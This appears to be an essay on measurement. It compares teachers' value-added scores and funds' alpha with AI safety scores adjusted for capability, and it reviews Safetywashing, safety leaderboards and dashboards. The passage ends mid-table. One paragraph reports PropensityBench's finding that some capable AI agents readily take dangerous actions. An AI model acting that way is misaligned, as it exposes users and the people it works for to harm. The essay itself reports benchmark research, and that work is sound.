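# Value-added models and risk-adjusted returns as precedents for capability-adjusted AI safety scores

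## How a score is adjusted for a baseline in schools, funds and AI

A baseline-adjusted score measures the part of performance that some other measured factor does not predict. School systems rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores after controlling for the pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics. Investors similarly assess fund managers using alpha, a fund's average return beyond what its exposure to the market, or to several risk factors, predicts.

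Some AI researchers now adjust safety test scores for a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models tend to score higher on many of these tests, so a high raw score may reflect little besides general capability. Nobody appears to have paid or penalised an AI developer based on an adjusted safety score yet. Teaching and finance have used adjusted scores for decades, often with money and jobs at stake, so they are useful precedents.

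### The shared calculation

The evaluator starts with a baseline, meaning the measured factor whose influence is to come out of the score: prior test scores for a teacher, the market's return for a fund, general capability for an AI model. Data on many pupils, months or models give a line relating outcomes to the baseline. Reading off the line gives a predicted score, and subtraction does the rest:

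residual = actual score − score predicted from the baseline

The evaluator then credits the residual to the teacher, manager or developer under review. This step is an interpretation that the arithmetic does not support, because the residual contains everything the baseline failed to predict. In a school, that includes the effects of good teaching, a flu outbreak in test week and any advantage that the pupils' earlier scores did not capture.

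### Teachers

Researchers usually express test scores in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread: a pupil at +1 SD outscores roughly five in six of the others. In its simplest form the calculation is

value-added = class average this year − (slope × class average last year)

If a class averaged 0.40 SD above the mean last year and the slope is 0.7, its predicted average this year is 0.28 SD above the mean. If the class actually averages 0.30 SD above the mean, the teacher's value-added is 0.02 SD.

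The class's score fell from 0.40 to 0.30, but its teacher still comes out slightly ahead because the slope is below 1. Part of any high score is luck on the day, which does not carry over, so a high-scoring group tends to fall back towards the mean even under an ordinary teacher. *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015) puts the usual slope at 0.6 to 0.8. The example teacher's value-added is +0.06 at a slope of 0.6 and −0.02 at 0.8. Some studies fix the slope at 1, so that value-added is the change in score, and the same teacher then gets −0.10.

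Real systems adjust scores pupil by pupil. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) used more than 18 million test scores from a large American school district. They regressed each pupil's score on earlier scores, demographic traits and the characteristics of the class and school, then averaged the residuals by class. To predict a teacher's effect in a given year, they used that teacher's class averages from other years, with the average teacher's effect set at zero. They estimated that a teacher one SD better than average raises maths scores by about 0.14 SD, which is about seven times the 0.02 in the example.

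One class is a small sample, and its average residual is noisy. Evaluators commonly respond with shrinkage: they pull each estimate towards the average teacher, and pull harder when the estimate is noisier. In the formula that Koedel and colleagues give,

shrunken estimate = w × raw estimate + (1 − w) × average value-added

w = variance of true teacher effects ÷ (variance of true teacher effects + error variance of this teacher's estimate)

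If the error in a teacher's estimate has the same spread as the true differences between teachers, w is one half and the 0.02 above becomes 0.01. As more classes come in, the error variance falls, w rises towards 1, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the teacher's own record. Shrinking deliberately biases estimates towards the average, so an excellent new teacher will get a middling number for a while. Chetty and colleagues need no separate shrinking step because they regress one year's class average on the other years' averages, which already gives a noisy record little weight. Their weights also favour recent classes, since teachers get better or worse over time.

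Academic work on value-added models goes back to *Teacher Characteristics and Gains in Student Achievement* (Hanushek, 1971), which used records of individual third graders in one school district to ask, among other things, "do teachers count?" The name came from production economics, where value-added is the amount each stage of manufacture adds to a product's worth. *The Distribution of Teacher Quality and Implications for Policy* (Hanushek and Rivkin, 2011) dates the policy interest from Tennessee's adoption of the idea. In the early 1980s, William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, began to explore whether test scores could be used to evaluate teachers. According to Education Week (2000), Sanders and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office offering to use a statistical method that a Cornell animal breeder had developed, and tried it on three years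 of scores from Knox County. The legislature adopted Sanders's system in 1992, *The Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System (TVAAS)* (Sanders and Horn, 1994) described it for researchers, and the first reports on individual teachers followed in 1996. The state still uses growth measures to evaluate educators and grade schools, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2025-26 Use of TCAP Assessments and Growth Measures* (2026).

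### Funds

A fund that takes more market risk should earn more when the market rises, whether or not its manager has any skill. Beta measures that exposure: it is the amount by which a fund's return moves, on average, when the market's return moves by one point. The adjusted score is

alpha = fund return − [risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate)]

where the risk-free rate is what a safe asset such as a short-dated government bond pays. Suppose a fund returns 12% while the market returns 10% and the risk-free rate is 2%. If its beta is 1.2, the prediction is 2 + 1.2 × 8 = 11.6%, and alpha is 0.4%. The fund beat the market by two points, and 1.6 of them came from carrying extra market risk.

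The formula grew out of a theory of asset prices that William Sharpe, John Lintner and Jack Treynor developed independently in the 1960s. In that theory, an asset's expected return above the risk-free rate equals its beta times the market's expected return above the same rate. Jensen (1967), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, turned this into a test of managers by regressing each fund's yearly return above the risk-free rate on the market's. The theory implies an intercept of zero, but Jensen estimated the intercept from the data and treated it as the manager's contribution. Alpha is therefore an average over a fund's whole record, and the 0.4% in the example would be one year's figure in that average, including luck.

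Jensen had between 10 and 20 annual returns for each of 115 funds, whereas analysts today usually use monthly returns. Each fund has its own series of returns, so each alpha has its own margin of error. The lowest alpha in the sample, about −8% a year for an aerospace fund, was based on 13 observations and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

### AI models

For an AI model the baseline is a capability score, one number that summarises its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ren and colleagues built theirs from 12 such tests. They put the results on a common scale and took the weighted combination along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. They reported how strongly each safety test correlated with this number. A capability-adjusted safety score goes a step further and computes what is left for each model:

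capability-adjusted safety score = safety test result − (intercept + slope × capability score)

Three invented models are enough to see it work. The best-fitting line through them has an intercept of 75 and a slope of 12.5.

| Model | Capability | Safety result | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 60 | 62.5 | −2.5 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| C | 1 | 85 | 87.5 | −2.5 |

Model C has the highest raw safety score but falls below its predicted score. Model B scores five points lower than C but ranks first after adjustment. A buyer choosing a model to deploy might reasonably still prefer C, because the raw score reflects the behaviour users will encounter. The adjusted score instead measures whether a model is safer than others of similar ability.

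A close forerunner of this score comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied how well image classifiers handle photographs that differ from the standard test set. In their example, one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the altered one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the altered test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Their measure, "effective robustness", is accuracy on the altered test minus the accuracy that a fitted line predicts from the standard test. They rescaled both axes before fitting the line because accuracies near 100% have little room to rise, and on one altered test the fit was almost perfect.

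In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety tests. Their capability score was the average of two question-and-answer tests, MMLU, which covers general academic knowledge, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They converted the results to ranks, regressed the safety ranks on the capability ranks, and kept one residual per model for each test. They wanted to learn whether a safety test relates to other behaviour after adjusting for capability. They were not trying to rate individual developers, although a rating would start from the same residuals.

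### What a score of zero means

Residuals from an ordinary fitted line average zero across the group used to fit it, because the line minimizes the sum of their squares. If they averaged +1, for example, raising the line by one point would make that sum smaller. The same reasoning applied to the slope shows that the residuals have no remaining linear relation to the baseline within that group, which is the purpose of the adjustment.

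A model's score therefore depends on which other models it is compared with. Adding a fourth model to the table, with capability 0 and a safety result of 95, leaves the slope at 12.5 but raises the line by five points. The residuals become −7.5, 0, −7.5 and +15, so Model B drops from +5 to zero without any change in its behaviour. If every developer made its model ten points safer, all the residuals would stay the same.

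Tennessee's teacher scores are designed so that about half the estimates land above zero and half below every year. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2023), the manual from the software company that calculates the scores, describes two models that both have this result. One predicts each pupil's result from at least three earlier tests and sets the effect of the average teacher to zero. The other measures whether pupils kept their place in the statewide distribution. The Texas manual, SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024), likewise ties expected growth to the average teacher. Tennessee then divides each estimate by its standard error to sort teachers into five levels, and the top level requires an estimate two standard errors above zero. Of about 13,000 elementary ratings for 2025 in SAS's *Teaching Effectiveness* (2026), 38% fell in the middle level, 29% above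 it and 33% below.

In the early years, Tennessee compared pupils' gains with those of a national sample, so in principle every school in the state could have passed. An outside standard like this can show a whole group improving, but somebody has to justify the standard. Baker and Xu (1995), in *The Measure of Education*, a review for the state's Comptroller, doubted that the national figures were a good yardstick. The figures required a gain of 4 points in seventh-grade social studies and 12 in eighth, and nobody had explained the difference.

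Alpha also has an external baseline. Jensen called it an "absolute" measure, because zero is what an investor could expect from buying shares at random and holding them. A set of funds' alphas need not average zero, and those in Jensen's study averaged −1.1% a year after expenses. Taori and colleagues used a partly external baseline for AI by fitting their line only to 78 standard classifiers, which had no special training for robustness. Those classifiers' scores centre on zero, but the specially trained ones can all lie above the line or all below it. Evaluators of language models could also use a fixed reference group, provided they could agree on which models count as ordinary.

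### Where the settings differ

The subtraction is common to all three settings, but the data behind it are not.

| | Teacher | Fund | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pupils' earlier test scores | Market return | Capability score |
| Timing of the baseline | Before the teacher's year begins | Same months as the fund's return | Alongside the safety test |
| Source of the slope | Many pupils, each with a before and an after | The fund's own history | A line across different models |
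| Data on each one rated | A class of pupils every year | A return every month | Usually one residual per test |
| Meaning of zero | The average teacher, in most current systems | What the market pays for the same risk | The average of the models in the fit |

Each fund has its own beta, so a fund that holds stable shares gets a different prediction from one that holds volatile shares. AI models have to share a slope, because each has only one pair of capability and safety scores, and one point cannot define a line. The prediction for each model therefore assumes that safety rises with capability at the same rate for every developer in the pool. A single residual also gives no direct way to tell a lasting trait from a lucky run, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test.

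Using a shared slope can also subtract part of what the score is meant to measure. If better teachers tend to get higher-scoring pupils, a line fitted through all pupils will attribute some of the good teaching to the pupils' earlier scores, and the adjustment will remove it. Chetty and colleagues avoided this by estimating the slope only from differences among pupils of the same teacher. This hardly mattered in their data, where estimates with and without the precaution correlated at 0.98, because most of the variation in pupils' characteristics lies within classrooms. The precaution is unavailable when each AI model has only one capability score, because all of the variation is then between models. If the developers of the most capable models also put the most work into safety, the line will attribute some of the effect of that work to capability, and the adjustment will remove it from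 their scores. This is an inference from how the regression works, and the size of the effect would depend on the models in the pool.

It also matters when the baseline is set. Last year's test scores are fixed before this year's teacher meets the class. A fund manager cannot move the market, but can change the fund's exposure to it at any time. Jensen worked out that if a manager raises exposure before the market rises and cuts it before a fall, the regression understates beta and overstates alpha. He accepted this error because it favored managers who had real forecasting ability.

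An AI developer has more influence over the baseline than a teacher or fund manager does. A teacher starts with students' earlier test scores, but a developer builds the capability that its baseline measures, often in the same training run that shapes the model's safety. A change in training can therefore move both the safety score and the baseline used to predict it. Taori and colleagues saw this happen with classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious alterations to images. On an altered test made of video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points above the accuracy predicted from their results on standard frames. Yet for one common design, the specially trained versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. Their accuracy on standard frames had also fallen, which lowered the prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore measured both the gap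 between actual and predicted accuracy and the change in accuracy on the altered test. They counted a training method as useful only if it improved both.

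## The case for judging performance net of a baseline

Defenders of adjusted scores argue that people will compare teachers, funds and AI models whether or not anyone adjusts the figures, and that an unadjusted comparison also rests on a strong assumption. Ranking teachers by class average gives the same order as ranking them by residuals from a line that predicts this year's scores from last year's with a slope of zero. This assumes that last year's scores have no bearing on this year's, but the slope in school data is usually 0.6 to 0.8.

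Raw scores also create poor incentives, because people can raise them without getting better at teaching, picking shares or making models safe. A teacher can move to a school with stronger pupils, a fund manager can take on more market risk before prices go up, and an AI developer can train a larger model.

### Fund returns with the market taken out

US share prices rose strongly between 1945 and 1964, so a fund could earn good returns for its savers without any skill on the manager's part. In Jensen's regressions, the market's movements accounted for an average of 86.5% of the variation in a fund's yearly returns. The 115 funds also differed widely in exposure, with betas from 0.22 to 1.41. In a year when the market beats the risk-free rate by 7 points, the formula predicts a margin of about 1.5 points for the fund with the lowest beta and 9.8 for the one with the highest. Ranking the funds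 by raw returns for that year would largely rank them by beta, and the order would reverse in a bad year for the market.

The adjustment helps the funds. Their average beta was only 0.84, so they carried less risk than the market, and Jensen pointed out that a plain comparison with a market index would be biased against them. In the same good year, a fund with that beta should trail the index by 1.1 points because it carries less risk. Even with this allowance, the funds underperformed, with an average alpha of −1.1% a year after expenses and negative alphas for 76 of the 115.

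Jensen then added management costs back to the returns, in case the managers could forecast prices but charged more than their forecasts earned. The average rose to −0.4%, with 48 funds above zero. For 1955–64, the years with actual expense figures for every fund, it was −0.1%, with 60 funds above zero. He lacked the data to add back brokerage commissions, and he concluded that the funds' trading had not quite earned enough to cover even those.

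Only three funds had positive alphas that passed the usual test of statistical significance. Luck would produce five or six such alphas among 115 funds with no skill. Jensen's result depends on the market model being right, but most of the errors he identified would have exaggerated the managers' ability, which makes the absence of visible skill more convincing.

### Class averages with and without earlier scores

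Researchers can check how much the adjustment improves predictions about teachers. Suppose a model predicts that one teacher's pupils will outscore another's by 0.10 SD. If pupils were randomly assigned to the two teachers and the actual gap was 0.06 SD, the model's forecast bias would be 40%, the share of the predicted gap that did not appear. Chetty and colleagues estimated forecast bias for several models, using changes in teaching staff as a stand-in for random assignment.

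| What the model controls for, besides year and grade | Forecast bias | Gap that appears when the model predicts 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw averages) | about 66% | 0.034 |
| Everything in the full model except earlier scores | 45.4% | 0.055 |
| Pupils' own earlier scores in the same subject | 10.2% | 0.090 |
| Pupils' own earlier scores in maths and English | 4.8% | 0.095 |
| The full model | 2.6% | 0.097 |

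When teachers are compared on raw average scores, about two-thirds of the predicted difference between them is not real. Controlling for a single earlier score per pupil removes most of this error, but with demographic and other information and no earlier scores, almost half the predicted difference is still not real. Chetty and colleagues suggest that large schools assign pupils to classes mainly on last year's results and factors correlated with them, so a model that controls for those results accounts for most of the sorting.

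The bias in the full model is disputed. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a comment on the work, repeated the analysis with North Carolina data and estimated the bias at about 15%. An error of that size could make individual teachers' ratings unfair, but it is far smaller than the error in raw averages.

The table is less encouraging for AI safety scores. Value-added models do well when the baseline is an earlier measurement of the same outcome, and much worse when it consists of other facts about the pupils. Because a capability score is not an earlier safety score, adjusting for it may, by analogy, leave more error than the 5% figure suggests, although nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI models.

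### Earnings and college attendance

A teacher might raise test scores by drilling pupils for the test, in which case value-added would predict scores and little else. To examine this, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff used tax records to follow pupils into adulthood in a companion paper, also from 2014. Rothstein reproduces their main estimates. Pupils whose teacher was one SD better on value-added were 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at age 20 and earned about $350 more at age 28, or $8,750 in that year for a class of 25. If the link is causal, it is strong evidence that the residual reflects something worth rewarding.

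The economists first adjusted the later outcomes for pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics. They then compared the adjusted class averages with the teachers' value-added, with no further controls at this step. Rothstein objects that family background predicts adult outcomes very strongly, even where it adds little to predictions of one year's growth in test scores. In North Carolina, schools whose teachers had higher value-added also had fewer pupils on free lunches and higher earlier scores. Some of the $350 may therefore be due to family background rather than teaching.

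The estimates change with the controls. Adding parents' characteristics from tax returns lowered the original figures to 0.71 points and $286. Rothstein had no earnings data, but he found similar positive links between teachers' value-added and high school graduation, college plans and grades. Controlling at the second step for the make-up of each teacher's classes shrank those links by 14% to 45%. When he repeated the companion paper's check based on staff changes and controlled for changes in pupils' earlier scores, none of his five outcomes showed a statistically significant effect.

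Chetty and colleagues reply that such controls can remove real teacher effects. If well-informed parents seek out teachers who improve their children's prospects, controlling for the kind of pupil a teacher attracts removes part of the teacher's contribution. Rothstein accepts that this is possible but sees little reason to assume it. His own estimates from comparing classes remain positive with the extra controls, so there may well be some long-run link, though probably a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. The evidence that value-added identifies teachers who raise test scores is much stronger than the evidence that those teachers change their pupils' adult lives.

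### Safetywashing and AI safety tests

The argument reached AI safety testing in 2024 with *Safetywashing*, which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ren and colleagues use the title to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, and they wanted to find out which safety tests allow this.

Their capability score, introduced earlier, is a weighted sum of a model's results on the 12 capability tests, each rescaled to an average of zero and a spread of one across 26 chat models:

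capability score = w₁ × result₁ + w₂ × result₂ + … + w₁₂ × result₁₂

The weights are those that spread the models' scores most widely, given that their squares must add up to one. The score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a single number summarises the 12 tests fairly well. The published examples range from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

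Next, Ren and colleagues put every safety test on a scale where higher means safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation is 100% if models rank in the same order on both measures, and −100% if the order is reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

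| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
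| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less ruthlessly in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Is less inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

They concluded that about half of the safety tests are closely tied to general capability. On MT-Bench, a developer can expect a higher score just by training a bigger model. On the tests at the bottom of the table, raw scores tend to put capable models at a disadvantage, much as a plain comparison with the index did to Jensen's cautious funds.

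The strongest example involves calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

If a model gives the same confidence on every question and is right a share p of the time, the refinement term of its Brier score is p × (1 − p). A weak model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model does better on a test that many people would read as a measure of honesty about uncertainty.

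Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. A measure that uses only the calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with it.

Ren and colleagues use these correlations to screen tests, not to rank models by their residuals. In the earlier worked example, capability and safety put models A, B and C in the same order, so the rank correlation is 100% and the test would be flagged. An adjusted score would instead rank the models and place B first. Ren and colleagues ask the makers of new safety tests to report the correlation with capability and to look for safety properties that do not rise with capability. They also ask developers not to claim better safety based on capability alone.

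Ren and colleagues doubt that adjustment would last. Early research on image classifiers proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work went back to measures without the control. Test makers' warnings have also been ignored. One part of the BBQ test of social bias mainly checks ordinary question-answering and has a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's makers presented that part as a check of question-answering, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer tests that leave capability out by design, as the better calibration measure does, because then nobody has to remember to adjust the scores.

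The correlations can also help researchers decide what to work on. If a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, researchers can leave it to the developers and work on problems that scale will not fix. The figures need care, though, because the 2024 pool ranged from tiny models to large ones, and a wide range tends to strengthen a correlation. The same tests might show weaker correlations among today's leading models, which span a narrower range.

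### How developers and dashboards report safety now

Some newer safety tests report how their scores relate to capability, with mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, especially proprietary ones. The two tests used different measures of capability and different safety tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, and neither establishes how scores on a new safety test would relate to capability.

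Raw scores are still common. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives each of 14 models an average safety score between 0.17 and 1.00, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied at the top. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. This raw figure is directly useful to someone worried about attackers, whereas knowing that a model is hard to break for a model of its ability would not help them.

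The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, also uses raw test results. Its *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists averages from a Stanford set of five tests, from 0.84 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. The company grades cover much more than model behaviour. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the summer edition of the index combined technical risk assessment with governance, transparency, documented harms and other factors.

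The Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* worked, launched a dashboard in late 2025 that shows safety beside capability. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard's Risk Index is a plain average of six tests, and separate indexes measure skill with text and images. Gemini 3 Pro led both capability indexes at launch but came ninth on risk. The six tests include MACHIAVELLI, a jailbreak test and a calibration measure, all areas where *Safetywashing* had found low or negative correlations with capability in 2024. The dashboard seems to follow that study's advice to choose tests that do not simply reward capability, then publish the results unadjusted.

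Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform covering 15 developers, gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these are reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. This method uses both scores without assuming that safety should rise with capability at any particular rate.

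This kind of display also works better when scores are tied. On Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA*, a leaderboard for AI agents working on general assistant tasks, the top nine agents all have a safety score of 1.00, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 74.7%. Subtracting an upward-sloping fitted line would rank the least accurate of the nine first. With the two columns side by side, a reader can see both the tie and the gap in accuracy.

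The UK's AI Security Institute has published another way to simplify safety results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety tests on 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. Their approach separates kinds of safety, which a single residual cannot do.

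Developers mostly use capability to decide how much protection a model needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI activated extra safeguards for models it classed as "High capability". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons-related capability threshold. Under these policies, more capable models face stricter requirements, but developers don't have to estimate how safe a typical model of the same ability would be. No developer appears to publish a capability-adjusted safety score.

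Nobody appears to have proposed in 2026 that dashboards or developers publish capability-adjusted safety scores. The closest work is *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on particular tasks and tracked both task accuracy and responses to harmful requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began answering harmful requests with a single letter or word. An automated judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe, so a loss of capability was recorded as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues want evaluators to measure capability and safety together to catch such errors, but they do not subtract one from the other. Wang and colleagues, who did calculate residuals for their research, ask only that published safety scores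 come with an explanation of what they measure, how they are calculated and which models they cover.

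## The case against adjusted scores, and the case for limited use

Defenders of adjusted scores mostly compare them with raw scores, and many critics agree that adjusted scores are better. They object when an evaluator credits the residual to a particular teacher and then uses it to decide on pay or dismissal. Some critics hold that no residual can support such a judgement. Others would use adjusted scores to compare large groups, do research or spot problems, but not to judge individuals.

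### What a residual contains

Psychologists argued about this long before school districts did. To find out who had improved most, they often subtracted each person's earlier test score from the later one. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, objected that chance errors in the earlier test distort the result. Suppose an average pupil has a bad day at the first test and scores 0.5 SD below the mean, then scores at the mean on an ordinary day a year later. The pupil appears to have gained 0.5 SD without learning any more than anyone else.

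Subtracting a prediction shrinks this error but does not remove it. With a slope of 0.7, the pupil's predicted score is −0.35 SD and the residual is +0.35 SD, all of it due to one bad day. In general,

error in residual = error in later score − slope × error in earlier score

Cronbach and Furby list several reasons why someone might beat the prediction. The person may have started with a useful attribute that the baseline did not cover. The first test may have scored them too low, or the second too high. They may have hit on a good tactic by accident or had a run of luck, and Cronbach and Furby thought luck was very hard to rule out. The same reasons could explain Model B's +5 in the earlier invented example. Its developer may have done good safety work, but the capability tests may also have underrated the model, or the safety test may have happened to suit it.

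The adjustment can also remove too much. Cronbach and Furby argue that the part removed to get a residual usually includes some real improvement, so the residual is not a corrected measure of improvement. Similarly, adjusting with a shared slope can remove some of the effect of good teaching.

Even an accurately measured gain can mislead. Cronbach and Furby discuss experiments in which people practised a physical skill. Quick thinkers probably improved first because they understood the task sooner. In the later trials they gained less than slower thinkers, who were still working the task out. Someone who saw only those later gains might conclude that quick thinking was a handicap.

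They advised researchers to stop calculating change scores for most purposes and to keep the two measurements separate in the analysis, much as Concordia AI's display, described earlier, shows capability beside safety. They made an exception for identifying unusual people for study or special help, but even then they wanted the prediction to use everything known about the person at the start. A large residual is then a reason to look more closely at that person.

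Cronbach and Furby had individual learners in mind. A teacher's value-added score averages over a whole class, and often over several years, so one pupil's bad day matters much less. But averaging doesn't remove an advantage that a teacher's pupils share and the baseline doesn't capture. Cronbach and Furby quote the psychometrician Frederic Lord on this problem. He wrote that "there simply is no logical or statistical procedure" that reliably allows for existing differences between groups.

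In 2010, when some American states were considering basing up to half of a teacher's evaluation on test scores, ten education researchers made a similar case in *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers*. Baker, Barton and colleagues agree that value-added is fairer than comparing class averages, this year's class with last year's, or raw gains, but they doubt that it isolates the teacher's effect. If a history teacher shows pupils how to write essays, the English teacher may get the credit. A physics class or a private tutor can raise maths scores.

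Summers also distort value-added scores. Most models compare one spring's test with the next, so a year's growth includes a summer in which poorer pupils tend to lose ground in reading and better-off pupils may gain. Baker and colleagues cite research finding that three-quarters of schools in the bottom 20% would leave that group if the ranking took account of what pupils learn outside school.

Controlling for earlier scores does not fully account for such differences if, as Baker and colleagues argue, home circumstances affect how fast pupils progress as well as where they start. They cite a study in which the same teachers looked more effective when their classes had more advanced pupils and fewer from poor families. Comparing teachers only with colleagues at the same school removes differences between schools, but it makes a good teacher in an excellent school look weak.

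Baker and colleagues still accept test scores as a modest part of an evaluation based mainly on observation by supervisors and peers. Steven Klees, an education professor at the University of Maryland, rejects value-added measures more completely. According to the National Education Policy Center, he argues that a regression isolates a teacher's contribution only if it includes every confounding factor, measures each one correctly and has the right mathematical form, conditions he considers impossible to meet.

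By that standard, almost no study of cause and effect outside an experiment would count. The forecast-bias estimates in the previous section, from about 3% to 15%, suggest that a model can miss many influences and still predict differences between teachers fairly well. But forecast bias is an average over many teachers, so a model with low forecast bias could still be badly wrong about a few, such as those who teach most of a school's disabled pupils. A dismissed teacher would have good reason to raise this.

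### Use for groups, research and diagnosis

The American Statistical Association took a middle position in its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014). It reported that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers. Opponents of value-added models often quote this range, but the association warned that it does not mean teachers have little effect.

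Taking square roots converts the range into the units used earlier. If teachers account for 1% of the variation, a teacher one SD better than average raises scores by 0.10 SD; if they account for 14%, by 0.37 SD. Chetty and colleagues' estimate of 0.14 SD for maths corresponds to about 2% of the variation, and they regard an effect of that size as important.

The small percentage does make the measurement harder. If teachers account for 2% of the variation, and the model misses another difference between classes that also accounts for 2%, the scores would vary as much because of the missed difference as because of the teachers.

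For groups, the American Statistical Association sees a clearer role. An evaluator can compare two training programmes by the average value-added of their graduates, because averaging over many teachers makes the estimates more stable. Suppose true teacher effects have an SD of 0.14 and the errors in individual estimates have the same SD. The average for 50 graduates then has a standard error of

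√[(0.14² + 0.14²) ÷ 50] = 0.028

which is a fifth of the error in a single teacher's estimate. This assumes that the errors are independent. If one programme sends most of its graduates to schools where the model undervalues teachers, the average will be wrong however many graduates it covers. The statisticians make the same point about time: extra years of data reduce noise but not a bias that recurs every year.

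The statement also accepts value-added as a diagnostic tool. Value-added scores can show a school where its pupils need help and how they did compared with others who had similar earlier scores, but not how to improve its teaching.

The statisticians are much more cautious about decisions on individuals. They cite a few studies that randomly assigned teachers to classes within a school. Teachers' earlier value-added scores predicted their new pupils' gains, but the correlations were generally below 0.5. Little depended on the scores in the districts studied, and the relationship might change once jobs depended on them. The statisticians also warn, from industrial quality control, that managers who react to random variation as if it were a real change in performance can make a system more erratic. A district that replaces a good teacher after an unlucky year would be an example.

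The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) set stricter terms the following year. It accepted that value-added may be better than some other ways of measuring teachers' effects, but denied that the models were "ready for use in educator or program evaluation". The statisticians, by contrast, had suggested comparing training programmes as a good use. *Research Group Latest to Caution Use of ‘Value Added’ for Teachers* (Sawchuk, 2015) quotes a passage that does allow the scores in evaluation and professional development, but only with sound tests, evidence for the specific purpose and other indicators.

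AERA listed eight technical requirements and warned that most evaluations could not meet them. As the National Education Policy Center's *Just Released* sets them out, an evaluator must:

- use tests with evidence of reliability and validity
- support each claim made from the scores with separate evidence
- draw on several years of data and enough pupils
- use tests that stay comparable over time
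- calculate no scores where suitable standardised tests are missing
- never use the scores alone
- keep monitoring the system, including its unintended effects
- report the margin of error in every score and rating

Mathematica's *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) replied that most value-added models in use easily meet these requirements. The two sides seem to interpret the requirements differently. A well-run system routinely uses several years of data and publishes a margin of error. Separate evidence for each claim is much harder to provide if it must show that a low score is a valid ground for dismissal, not just that scores predict later scores.

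Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* questions why the AERA statement did not give similar warnings about the alternatives. Principals' ratings and classroom observations also contain errors, and a district that drops value-added measures will rely on them more. This is a fair complaint about the AERA statement, which recommends observation and peer review as promising alternatives, but it does not make value-added measures more accurate.

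### When jobs and pay depended on the scores

The best-known evidence that high-stakes evaluation can work comes from Washington, DC. In 2009–10 the city's schools introduced IMPACT, which gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) lists its components.

| Component | Reading and maths teachers, grades 4–8 | Other general-education teachers |
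|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own value-added | 50% | 0% |
| Classroom observations | 35% | 75% |
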